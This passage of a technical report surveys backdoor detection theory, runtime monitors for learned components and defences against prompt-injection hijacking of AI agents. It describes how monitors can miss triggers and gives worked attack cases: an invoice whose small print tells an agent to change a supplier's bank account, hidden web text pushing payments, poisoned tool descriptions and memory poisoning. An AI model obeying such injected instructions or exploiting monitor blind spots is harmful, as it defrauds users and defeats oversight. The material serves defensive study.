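| Summary of weight changes, LoRA adapter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

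A clean result is good evidence against the kind of backdoor in the top row, but no evidence against the kind in the bottom row, because there the search returns a clean result for every adapter. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect can't tell which row applies. The auditor's remaining concern should also depend on how likely tampering was before the search.

Running several searches helps less when they miss the same backdoors. If two methods each catch 70% of backdoors and their misses are unrelated, 9% escape both. If both methods depend on the trigger being a short phrase, their misses will tend to overlap, and as many as 30% could escape. A search for trigger phrases and a check of training data fail for different reasons, so they work better together than two searches for trigger phrases.

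The detection rates come from tests on backdoors that researchers planted, usually of a few kinds and often in small models, and a real attacker could use something else. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers on the Microsoft study, as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Mathematicians have proved a stronger version of this claim for some models.

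### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any refusal into an approval by making a tiny change to the application, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount.

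Let h be a model that an honest company would have produced, and h̃ the one with the backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| is negligible

The test outputs 1 when it classifies a model as backdoored. It is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Any efficient test flags backdoored and honest models at almost the same rate.

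The paper proves two results, for different kinds of access. If the bank can only query the model, an attacker can hide a backdoor in any model by adding a check for a digital signature. The model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature, which only the holder of the key can make. Finding an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. It does not rule out finding the signature check by inspecting the model's internals.

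The result is narrower for an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It covers models built on random Fourier features (an older technique that feeds the data through randomly chosen waves) and simple neural networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The company uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The backdoor stays undetectable even if the company reveals those numbers. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) have no efficient solution. The proof for neural networks assumes the same about finding a hidden, tightly connected group of nodes in a random graph.

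If digital signatures are secure, no detector that only queries a model can find every backdoor. The theorem doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in the weights of a modern language model, and it doesn't make the backdoors in the experiments above any harder to find.

Whether a defender can find a backdoor also depends on what the attacker controls. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The model then has to learn the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. If it can learn the rule from 500 labelled examples, a defender with 500 such examples can recover the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn, training can't install it either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.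 The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This rules out a cryptographically protected trigger for the most common kind of backdoor. But the defender needs examples already labelled as triggers, which in practice means someone has already found the backdoor. Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The 2022 theorem also still holds, because its attacker works through the random numbers or builds the signature check directly into the model.

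### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces a defence that works on some undetectable backdoors. The paper compares this defence to washing your hands without checking for germs first. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the 2022 theorem.

Their simplest example is a program P that adds numbers and starts again from 0 after 999. It gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, and the user doesn't know which. To add 27 and 45 safely, the user picks a random number, say 610, and proceeds as follows:

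1. Ask P for 27 + 610, which is 637.
2. Ask P for 45 − 610, which is −565, or 435 after wrapping around.
3. Ask P for 637 + 435, which is 1,072, or 72 after wrapping around.

The answer is 27 + 45, but the user never asked for that sum. Even if an attacker has sabotaged exactly that question, each of the three random-looking questions has only about a 15% chance of a wrong answer, so all three are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats the procedure with a thousand different random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly correct.

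The same idea works for a model if the quantity it predicts has a suitable structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this when the true answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes small decision trees. Their defence only queries the model, and they assume nothing about the model beyond what the user can check, such as its average accuracy. They do assume that the right answer depends on the inputs in one of these simple ways. If it does, the defence holds even against a backdoor that no test can find.

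Nobody knows a comparable method for deciding whether a photograph shows a cracked insulator, because there is no way to split that question into random-looking photographs and then add up the answers. The 2022 paper had analysed a more general remedy, which is to add random noise to the photograph. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's change to the input is. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that it fails if the backdoor covers all the similar inputs as well.

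*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) keeps detection as the goal but makes the defender's task easier. The defender is given a particular input and must decide whether it is the trigger. The attacker may alter the model in any way that changes its answers on at most a fraction ε of inputs, but the attack must work for a randomly chosen trigger.

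The defence is to learn the model's behaviour from its answers to random inputs, which the backdoor hardly ever affects. The defender predicts the answer to the suspicious input, repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the model's own answer differs from the prediction, the input is probably the trigger. With unlimited computing time, the chance of a mistake is roughly proportional to ε × d, where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of this type can label in every possible way. For d = 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the product is 0.001. For a large neural network, d can be in the billions or more, so the guarantee is useless unless the backdoor affects an extraordinarily small fraction of inputs.

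With realistic computing time, the defence works for any type of model that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. It fails for the most general type, which includes any program of reasonable size, if programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell apart two that behave identically. A large neural network is general enough to contain such a scrambled program. The proof doesn't address whether ordinary training would ever produce one.

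## Monitoring a learned component while it runs

If every search before release misses a backdoor, it can only be caught while the model is running. The drone needs its defect-recognition model because it can't calculate which insulators are cracked, so it can't check the model's answers against calculated ones, as the tank's controller did with its gauge. The right answer usually stays unknown until a person inspects the pylon.

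Monitors for learned components look for indirect signs of trouble, such as input that doesn't resemble the training data, disagreement between independent models, or output that is physically impossible or inconsistent over time. Engineers designed most of these monitors to catch accidental errors, so there is much less evidence that they work against attacks.

### Does the input look familiar?

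Neural networks tend to make more mistakes on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike their training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple detector for a model that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The detector measures each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges, and rejects the picture if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training pictures. It doesn't check what the picture shows, so it would accept a picture of a cow on the runway in ordinary daylight.

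*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder is trained only on the training pictures, it rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The difference between the original and the rebuilt picture therefore measures how unusual the input is.

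### From a score to a false alarm rate

A score of 340 means nothing on its own. Conformal prediction converts it into a p-value, which has the same meaning for any model and any score:

1. The engineer sets aside n ordinary examples for calibration and calculates the score of each.
2. When a new input arrives, the monitor calculates its score and counts k, the number of calibration scores that are at least as high.
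3. The p-value is p = (k + 1)/(n + 1).
4. The monitor raises an alarm if p is at or below a chosen level.

If one of 99 calibration pictures scores at least as high as the new picture, p is 2/100, or 0.02. A new picture from the same source as the others is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it ranks in the top two 2% of the time. An alarm level of 0.02 therefore gives a false alarm rate of 2%, and the engineer doesn't have to assume that the scores follow a bell curve.

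That 2% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 99 pictures, about one monitor in twenty would have a true false-alarm rate above 4.7%. Even 2% is far too high for a drone that checks ten pictures a second. To limit false alarms to one a day, the engineer would need a level of 1 in 864,000 and at least 863,999 calibration pictures, because p cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1).

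It is more practical to combine evidence from many inputs, as the cumulative sum did for sensor residuals. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this as a bet. In one version, the monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 2(1 − p) after each input, where p is the p-value from comparing that input with all earlier ones. A p-value of 0.02 nearly doubles the stake, 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and 0.9 cuts it to a fifth. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the system runs. Seven inputs in a row with p = 0.02 would raise it from 1 to 111. But the stake usually shrinks during normal operation, so this simple bet reacts slowly to a problem that begins an hour into a flight.

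### When successive frames look alike

All of this assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new ones is equally likely. A change in the surroundings breaks this assumption. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the examples of a sudden lighting failure in a warehouse and the slow growth of plants around a farm robot.

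Successive camera frames break the assumption even when nothing has changed, because each is nearly a copy of the one before. In a simulation by Cai and Koutsoukos, the autoencoder rebuilt a speed-limit sign poorly, and the p-values fell until the car had passed it. At 20 frames a second, a sign in view for two seconds produces 40 unusual frames. The bet counts them as 40 separate pieces of evidence, although only one unusual thing has happened. With p-values of 0.02, it would reach 100 in about a third of a second. Calibration suffers too, because 99 frames from five seconds of flight provide little more information than one example.

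Cai and Koutsoukos limit the problem by betting only on the last few frames, or on several variations of a single frame that the autoencoder generates. They tested both methods on a simulated braking system trained in light rain. Some settings gave no false alarms in 108 ordinary runs and detected the change in all 92 runs with heavier rain, within a second on average. With so few ordinary runs, the actual false alarm rate could still be nearly 3% of runs.

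A cleaner solution is to treat a whole flight as one example. The engineer scores each of 99 recorded flights by its most unusual moment and ranks the new flight among them. This works even if the frames within a flight are very similar, as long as the flights are comparable. However, the engineer needs 99 flights instead of 99 frames.

Adaptive conformal prediction corrects itself during operation. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use it to put a margin of error around a prediction of how safe a car's path will be. The rule is

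δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the error rate the engineer will accept, δₜ is the level in use at time t, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the last margin was too narrow and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each error lowers the level by 0.0095, which widens the margin, and each success raises the level by 0.0005. Over a long run, the error rate settles at 5% even if conditions keep changing. The method requires feedback soon after each prediction on whether it was right. A car gets this feedback about its path within seconds, but a drone may never get it about an insulator.

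### Do independent models agree?

If two defect-recognition models each miss 10% of cracks and their mistakes are unrelated, comparing their answers reveals 90% of the cracks that the first model misses. In practice, their mistakes can be related, for example when glare fools both. Two models built from the same poisoned data or the same altered base model can also share a backdoor and agree on the wrong answer, so the second model should use different training data and a different base model. It also needs its own computing power.

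Another check, which takes fewer resources, runs one model several times on the same input and measures how much its answers vary. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tried four such checks on a simulated robot, with ten answers at each step. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that a monitor flags and the share of successful runs that it does not flag. The four checks scored 55% to 63% on familiar tasks and 53% to 59% on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. This method is also a weak defence against a backdoor, because all ten answers come from the same altered weights and may all be wrong in the same way.

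### Is the output possible?

Some outputs can't be right whatever the input was, such as an insulator that moves three metres between frames. Dario and colleagues describe monitors that check the size and position of detected objects, or flag objects that vanish or change label from one moment to the next. These monitors are designed to detect inconsistencies like the Tempe car's changing labels for the pedestrian. Someone who knows the application has to write the rules.

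For a robot with a job to finish, consistency can mean steady progress. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe to estimate, from the activations of a robot's control model, how much of the task remains. The monitor then calculates

s = ζ̂ − (1 − t/μ)

where ζ̂ is the estimated share remaining, t is the time elapsed and μ is the average length of a successful run. If a task normally takes 20 seconds, a quarter of it should remain after 15. If the probe's estimate is 0.6, then s is 0.35, and the monitor raises an alarm if that exceeds the threshold. On six real-world tasks, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.78, which means that it would score a random failed run above a random successful one 78% of the time. It needs no examples of failure for training.

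### The Vanderbilt underwater vehicle

*Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) describes an early complete system of this kind, built at Vanderbilt University. The simulated underwater vehicle had six thrusters and a neural network that detected thruster faults. Because the fault detector was itself a learned component, the team gave it its own monitor.

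The detector took 13 inputs: the command to each thruster, the speed of each thruster, and the commanded change of heading. It chose among 22 answers. Twenty of these paired one of the four horizontal thrusters with one of five levels of lost power, one covered the two vertical thrusters, and one meant that there was no fault.

The assurance monitor used conformal prediction to calculate a p-value for every possible answer. Its score compared the input's distance from typical examples of that answer with its distance from the nearest alternative. The p-value of the detector's chosen answer was its "credibility", and 1 minus the highest p-value among the other answers was its "confidence". A last component, the evaluator, accepted the detector's answer if

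0.9 × credibility − 0.3 × confidence > −0.1

The researchers found these weights by search. An input unlike anything in the training data has a low p-value for every answer, so its credibility might be 0.05 and its confidence 0.98. The result is −0.25, and the evaluator rejects the answer.

On new missions with sharp turns, the detector alone was right 84.05% of the time. With the monitor and evaluator, Stojcsics and colleagues report a recall of 98.37%, with 12.54% of answers rejected. This recall doesn't seem to measure the same thing as the 84.05%. The published numbers are consistent if 98.37% is the share of the detector's correct answers that the evaluator accepted. In that case, about 94.5% of accepted answers were right, which is still a large improvement. Rejecting every answer for which the network's own confidence was below 99% worked far worse, because it discarded 81% of all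 answers.

The researchers then simulated 60 missions with a damaged thruster. The vehicle failed to finish 27 of them without fault detection, and 6 when it could detect the fault and redistribute the work among its thrusters. They ran no missions using the detector without its monitor, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the monitor.

The calibration data also had the weakness described above, because the researchers shuffled the individual seconds of 349 simulated runs before dividing them, which put near-copies of the training examples in the calibration set. The detector was right 92.6% of the time on that set, compared with 84% on the harder new missions.

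### A real robot arm in 2026

Park and colleagues tested newer monitors on a physical robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera pictures and written instructions into movements. The model failed at nearly four tasks in ten. Their own monitor, Hide-and-Seek, reads the model's activations and learns from recorded runs labelled only as successes or failures. Training pushes its highest score in each failed run above its highest score in the successful runs, so it learns which moments matter without having them labelled. The researchers set its thresholds from whole successful runs.

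| Monitor | Cubes, familiar tasks | Cubes, new tasks | Kitchen, familiar tasks | Kitchen, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | 96.6% | 91.4% | 96.8% | 97.2% |
| SAFE-MLP, which treats every moment of a failed run as a failure | 99.2% | 79.7% | 78.4% | 87.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the activations are | 68.3% | 68.1% | 77.9% | 63.0% |

The figures are balanced accuracies. Hide-and-Seek was the most consistent, and in simulation it took a thousandth of a second per step. The thresholds were loose, allowing false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful runs. The actual rate must have been lower in some cases, because a score of 97.2% is impossible if more than 5.6% of successful runs set off an alarm.

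### Harmless novelty and ordinary-looking attacks

The weak results for unusual activations reflect the general problem that an unfamiliar situation is not necessarily dangerous. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two monitors that used only the robot's input had an AUROC of about 0.88 when trained on every task, but only about 0.67 on new tasks.

Monitors can reject many pictures that the runway detector gets right. When Dario and colleagues added slight noise to the pictures, the input monitor rejected 99.8% of them, although the model was still right on 68%. On the ordinary test pictures, the model was wrong 20% of the time. A combination of three monitors, which checked the aircraft's position, the picture and the model's internal values, caught about half of those errors but also rejected 39% of the pictures that the model got right.

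Lin and colleagues avoid some of these false alarms by predicting whether the system is about to break a stated safety rule. They simulated a cart that balances a pole, then changed the gravity and the pole. The cart's movements became very unlike those in training, but in many cases the pole stayed up. A monitor that predicts the pole's angle need not raise an alarm in those cases.

A harmless input may still matter, though, to an engineer looking for subversion. Cai and Koutsoukos tested an attack that uses black lines painted on the road to steer a simulated car off course. Their monitor detected the lines in all 105 runs, 69 of which ended in a crash. The alarms in the other 36 runs were unnecessary for safety, but they still correctly indicated an attack.

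A monitor can also make the opposite error and pass a malicious input because it looks ordinary. A trigger 20 pixels square covers 0.04% of a one-megapixel image and may barely change its brightness or reconstruction error. If the model then reports "no crack" in every frame, a check for consistency between frames won't detect the attack either.

An attacker who knows how the score is calculated can look for changes that it doesn't detect. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a case in which a large change leaves the p-values unchanged. The data are pairs of numbers, x and y, in which y is normally about half of x, and the score measures how well y fits that relationship. The monitor detected a change when both averages moved from 0 to 2, because y no longer fitted x. It didn't detect a change when the average of x moved to 20 and that of y to 10, because the relationship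 still held, even though the new data didn't overlap with the old at all. A second score that measured the distance from the usual averages would have detected this change, but it might miss others. The example is mathematical, and nobody knows how often such blind spots occur in scores based on large neural networks.

The tests on the robots and the runway detector involved accidental failures, not attacks. Cai and Koutsoukos tested an attack, but it was designed to fool only the car, not their monitor.

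### Choosing a threshold by cost

If a false alarm costs F and a missed problem costs M, the monitor should raise an alarm when the probability of a real problem exceeds

F / (F + M)

If a false alarm costs $50 for a repeated flight and a miss costs $20,000, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever the probability of a real problem is above about 0.25%. Few monitors produce a trustworthy probability, so in practice an engineer compares thresholds by total cost. The table does this for 1,000 flights, one of which has a real problem.

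| Threshold | False alarm rate per flight | Detection rate | Cost if a miss costs $20,000 | Cost if a miss costs $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 95% | $10,990 | $19,990 |
| Medium | 5% | 80% | $6,498 | $42,498 |
| High | 1% | 50% | $10,500 | $100,500 |

The medium threshold is cheapest when a miss costs $20,000, and the low threshold is cheapest when a miss costs $200,000. A drone might reasonably use different thresholds over an empty field and over a road.

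When a miss would be catastrophic, the engineer can set a maximum miss rate instead of a maximum false alarm rate. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) did this for simulated test flights in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, calibrating their monitor on 50 flights that became unsafe. The monitor had to warn the pilot a quarter of a second before the aircraft exceeded its limit on sideways acceleration, and the share of late or missing warnings stayed below the level they chose. With 50 examples, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%.

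Both methods depend on numbers that are unknown for attacks. Using the cost table requires knowing how often attacks occur and what share the monitor would catch, and an attacker can change both. Calibrating on past attacks guarantees a miss rate only if future attacks resemble them, and an attacker who knows about the monitor has a strong reason to try a different kind.

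## Detecting that an AI agent has been hijacked

An attacker can hijack a software agent without changing its model. The agent reads emails, web pages and files for its user. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) explains that all of this text reaches the language model in one stream with the user's request, and that nothing in the stream reliably separates instructions from material to work on. When the model obeys an attacker's instruction in an email, its weights are still the ones the engineers approved, so every hash matches and there is no backdoor in the weights to find.

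This kind of attack, prompt injection, already happens outside laboratories. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Hostile text can also come from the agent's memory or from a tool. An agent reads each tool's description to learn how to use it, and according to *MCPTox* (2025), it may treat a command planted there as a required step. A compromised tool can also do the harm itself. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes one that supplied a fact of the day while sending the user's chat history to an attacker's phone number.

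### An agent that summarises invoices

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent to summarise this month's 12 invoices. The agent can read the inbox, look up suppliers and edit their records. After opening the seventh invoice, it proposes to replace that supplier's bank account number. The invoice contains small print instructing whoever processes it to make this change. If the edit goes through, the clerk will still get a good summary, but the company's next payment to the supplier will go to the attacker.

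### Classifying incoming text

The detector that needs the least compute is a small model that reads each document before the agent does and scores how closely it resembles an injection. If a clerk asks the agent to process invoices and one of them contains an instruction, the detector could pick up the instruction but wouldn't have the clerk's request to compare it with.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 of these classifiers on BIPIA, a collection of documents with planted attacks, and on two agent benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates office, travel, banking and chat tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service. To get text that was certainly harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task with no attack present. The table shows results for four of the classifiers. The detection rates use a threshold that flags 1% of harmless inputs, and the last column uses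 each classifier's default threshold.

| Classifier | Detection rate, BIPIA | Detection rate, AgentDojo | Detection rate, τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard had the best BIPIA score of the classifiers compared, but it misses nearly every attack on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it also gave the harmless message "Password updated." the highest possible score. Liu traced the difference to training data. PIGuard had trained on 1,116 BIPIA inputs, while Horizon-Labs had trained on text that looked like the output of agents' tools. Training on an attack's wording didn't help PIGuard detect it in an unfamiliar setting. It caught 52.1% of the τ-bench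 attacks whose text had appeared in its training data as short prompts, and 55.8% of the others.

Even a 1% false alarm rate is high for an agent that reads many documents. If false alarms are independent, an agent that reads 12 harmless invoices has an 11% chance of at least one. And if one document in 1,000 contains an attack, a classifier that detects 82% of attacks raises about 12 false alarms for every attack it catches. A company could pass the flagged documents to a larger language model for a second check, which takes about a second per document.

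Probes that detect prompt injections from the agent's activations instead of the text have scored an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. However, *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that simple statistics about the conversation, mostly the position of the text within it, scored 0.91 to 0.98 on the same kind of test. A probe with a high score may therefore have learned where the researchers usually put the injections.

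### Tracking where the data came from

Data-flow tracking ignores the wording and follows the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES that gives every piece of data a label for how far to trust it. With 0 for trusted and 1 for untrusted, the rule for combining labels is

label of the context = max(labels of everything in it)

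The clerk's request has label 0 and an invoice from outside the company has label 1, so the context's label becomes 1 when the agent reads one. A policy then forbids consequential actions, such as editing a supplier's record, while the label is 1. The system blocks the bank change without having to recognise the small print as an attack.

It typically errs by blocking legitimate work. If the clerk had also asked the agent to email the summary to a manager, the same policy could forbid the email. FIDES reduces this problem by storing untrusted text in a variable, so the planning model receives only the variable's name. If the planning model needs a fact from an invoice, a second model with no access to tools extracts it in a fixed format, such as a number for the total.

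With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. Costa and colleagues report that, with the policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with one model and 16% more with a stronger model. With the policy checks turned off, FIDES's added machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%.

A finer version records the source of each argument in a tool call. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) uses such records to train a classifier on an agent's normal behaviour. In the invoice case, the classifier's input would show that a sensitive argument, the account number, came from an outside document and not from the clerk. If the classifier is inconclusive, the system checks the case against a list of known values from trusted sources, then passes it to a language model if it is still unresolved.

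On 5,380 recorded runs, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of successful attacks and 3.6% of harmless runs. The checks that come before the language model added less than a hundredth of a second per run. But the trained system blocked 35.6% of harmless runs on the original tasks from AgentDojo and a similar benchmark. Many of those tasks tell the agent to take all the details from a file. If the task is "pay the bill", for example, the legitimate account number comes from the same kind of source as one planted by an attacker.

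### Comparing the action with the task

A language model can also act as a judge, comparing the proposed action with the user's request. The invoice case is easy to judge because a summary doesn't require changing a supplier's record. The judge has to check the tool's arguments as well as its name, since another clerk might properly ask the agent to correct a phone number in the same record. Checking the arguments matters in evaluations too. When *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* scored one set of runs by tool name alone, 21.7% of attacks appeared to succeed, compared with 1.2% when the arguments also had to match.

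A judge's accuracy depends heavily on its instructions. With carefully tuned instructions, the judge that Sequeira and Iqbal used, working alone, blocked 95.4% of attacks and allowed 98.0% of harmless runs. With an untuned version, the figures fell to 75.5% and 82.0%. Each decision took 1.2 seconds. Two smaller models that Liu tried as judges caught 54% to 78% of attacks in the agent benchmarks at a 1% false alarm rate.

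A judge can also flag a legitimate action because there is hostile text near it. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor called AgentWatcher, which reasons about the text that influenced an action. When the outside text agreed with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and 4 of 24 authorised ones. When the text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 48 actions, including the authorised ones.

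### Rerunning the step

If the small print caused the bank change, an agent that read the invoice without it would probably not propose the change. AttriGuard, a system that He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, describe, tests this before each tool call:

1. The agent proposes a call.
2. A language model rewrites the outside text to keep the facts but weaken anything that works as a command.
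3. The agent chooses its next action again, with the same request and history but the rewritten text.
4. If the same call appears with the same arguments, AttriGuard allows it. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the request. If the tool doesn't appear at all, AttriGuard blocks the call.

The quantity it tries to estimate is the control effect of the outside text,

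CE = log p − log p₀

where p is the probability of the call with the original text and p₀ is the probability with the commands removed. If the agent proposes the bank change 90% of the time with the original invoice and 1% of the time with the rewritten one, CE is about 4.5 (using natural logarithms). For opening the next invoice, the probabilities might be 95% and 93%, which gives 0.02. Commercial models often don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard relies on a single rerun.

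*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reverses AttriGuard's test by keeping the outside text and replacing the user's request with a neutral one. If the agent proposes the same call again, the call didn't depend on what the user wanted, and MELON raises an alarm. In the invoice case, both systems would flag the bank change, because it would disappear from AttriGuard's rerun and recur in MELON's.

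MELON raised false alarms on nine of AgentDojo's 97 tasks (9.28%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases posed real risks. Of the 66 missed attacks they examined, 73% achieved their goal through the agent's written answer, without a tool call. MELON would therefore miss an attack in which an invoice made the agent misstate a total in its summary. AttriGuard and Agent-Sentry don't cover such attacks either.

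Reruns also have trouble with legitimate actions that depend on outside data. Ahad and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay Alice but doesn't supply her account number. The agent looks it up, so the payment depends on outside text even though the user authorised it. They built 24 cases in which the only change was whether the user or a tool supplied such a value. A score measuring the outside text's influence moved towards "attack" in all 24 when the value came from the tool. On average, it moved further than when the recipient changed from Alice to an attacker. At a threshold that flagged no authorised actions, the score detected only 25% of unauthorised actions with one model and 37.5% with another.

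AttriGuard did poorly on these cases too, blocking 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It did better in complete runs of 14 ordinary tasks. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. However, in all nine cases where AttriGuard blocked an authorised action, the agent failed to achieve what the user wanted.

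### Which record settles the invoice case

| Method | What it would see | Typical error | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | A sentence on invoice 7 that gives an order | Misses attacks in unfamiliar formats and flags harmless records | Very little |
| Data-flow tracking | An edit to a record after reading an untrusted invoice, with an account number from that invoice | Blocks legitimate actions that depend on outside data | From milliseconds to many times the normal running time |
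| Comparison with the task | A request for a summary and an attempt to edit a record | Misjudges vague requests | About a second per action |
| Rerun with weakened outside text | The edit disappears | Blocks legitimate actions that the rerun doesn't reproduce | About three times the normal running time |
| Rerun without the user's request | The edit recurs | Flags tasks in which the user told the agent to follow outside instructions | About twice as many model calls |

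The clerk's saved request was only for a summary, so the edit was unauthorised whatever caused it. To find the cause, an investigator needs the original invoice and a log of the proposed call that includes the source of each argument. If the new account number appears only on invoice 7, next to an instruction to make the change, that is strong evidence of a hijacking. If the invoice just lists a new number under the total, with no instruction to change it, the agent may have exceeded its task by mistake.

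The software around the model should write this log. Agent-Sentry relies on the model to report where its arguments came from. It checks those reports against the retrieved text, but Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that an attacker might still influence the reports.

Suppose the clerk had asked the agent to summarise the invoices and also update any supplier details that had changed. The edit would then be authorised, and an invoice would be a normal source for the new account number. Sequeira and Iqbal concede that their judge won't reliably catch a forged invoice that looks genuine. The agent's log doesn't show whether the supplier really changed banks, so someone has to call the supplier on a phone number that was on file before the invoice arrived.

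### Checking memory and tools

If the agent had saved the false account number in its memory in January and tried to use it in March, a classifier that reads March's invoices would find nothing wrong. *MemAudit* (2026) points out that an agent can retrieve a stored entry repeatedly, so one poisoned entry can influence many later decisions.

Scanning documents before the agent saves anything from them can help detect memory poisoning. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), probes trained on as few as 125 documents detected poisoning attempts with an AUROC above 0.95. Filtering stored entries by a trust score is harder to get right. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found that a badly chosen threshold either blocked every entry or missed subtle attacks.

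A stored entry also needs a permanent record of its source, because the agent may summarise an outside document and later treat the summary as its own knowledge. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a defence that attaches the source when the agent writes the entry and keeps it through later summaries. In tests on eight models, attacks that hid an entry's source succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences and never against this one, with no loss of legitimate work. In the invoice case, this defence would make the March log show that the number came from an outside document in January.

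Tools need to be checked each time they change. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. *MCP-38* (2026) warns that a tool can pass a security review and later change its description or code, and that current MCP software doesn't alert the user. Comparing a hash of the tool's current definition with a hash of the approved version would reveal a changed description, but not a change to code that runs on someone else's server. *ETDI* (2025) proposes verified identities and definitions for tools, which would also expose a fake tool that copies a trusted tool's name.

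*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) adds a check in which a language model compares a tool's description with the user's task before the agent uses the tool. The model rejects a tool only if it is completely unrelated to the task. This reduces false alarms, but a poisoned tool for reading invoices would probably pass if the task involved invoices.

### When attackers adapt

Most of the results above come from fixed attacks, which researchers did not adapt to the defence being tested. The table compares several defences against such attacks.

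| Defence and agent model | Size of test | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, GPT-4o (Zhu and colleagues) | 97 tasks, 629 attack cases | Fell from 16.1% to 0.2% | Fell from 80.4% to 68.0% |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 (He and colleagues) | 92 tasks, 882 attack cases | Fell from 16.9% to 0% | Rose from 57.6% to 67.4% |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 (He and colleagues) | The same | Fell from 15.5% to 0% | Fell from 59.8% to 54.4% |
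| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 (He and colleagues) | The same | Fell from 16.9% to 0% | Fell from 57.6% to 38.0% |
| AgentWatcher (Ahad and colleagues) | 200 inputs | Fell from 16% to 0% | Fell from 60% to 28% |

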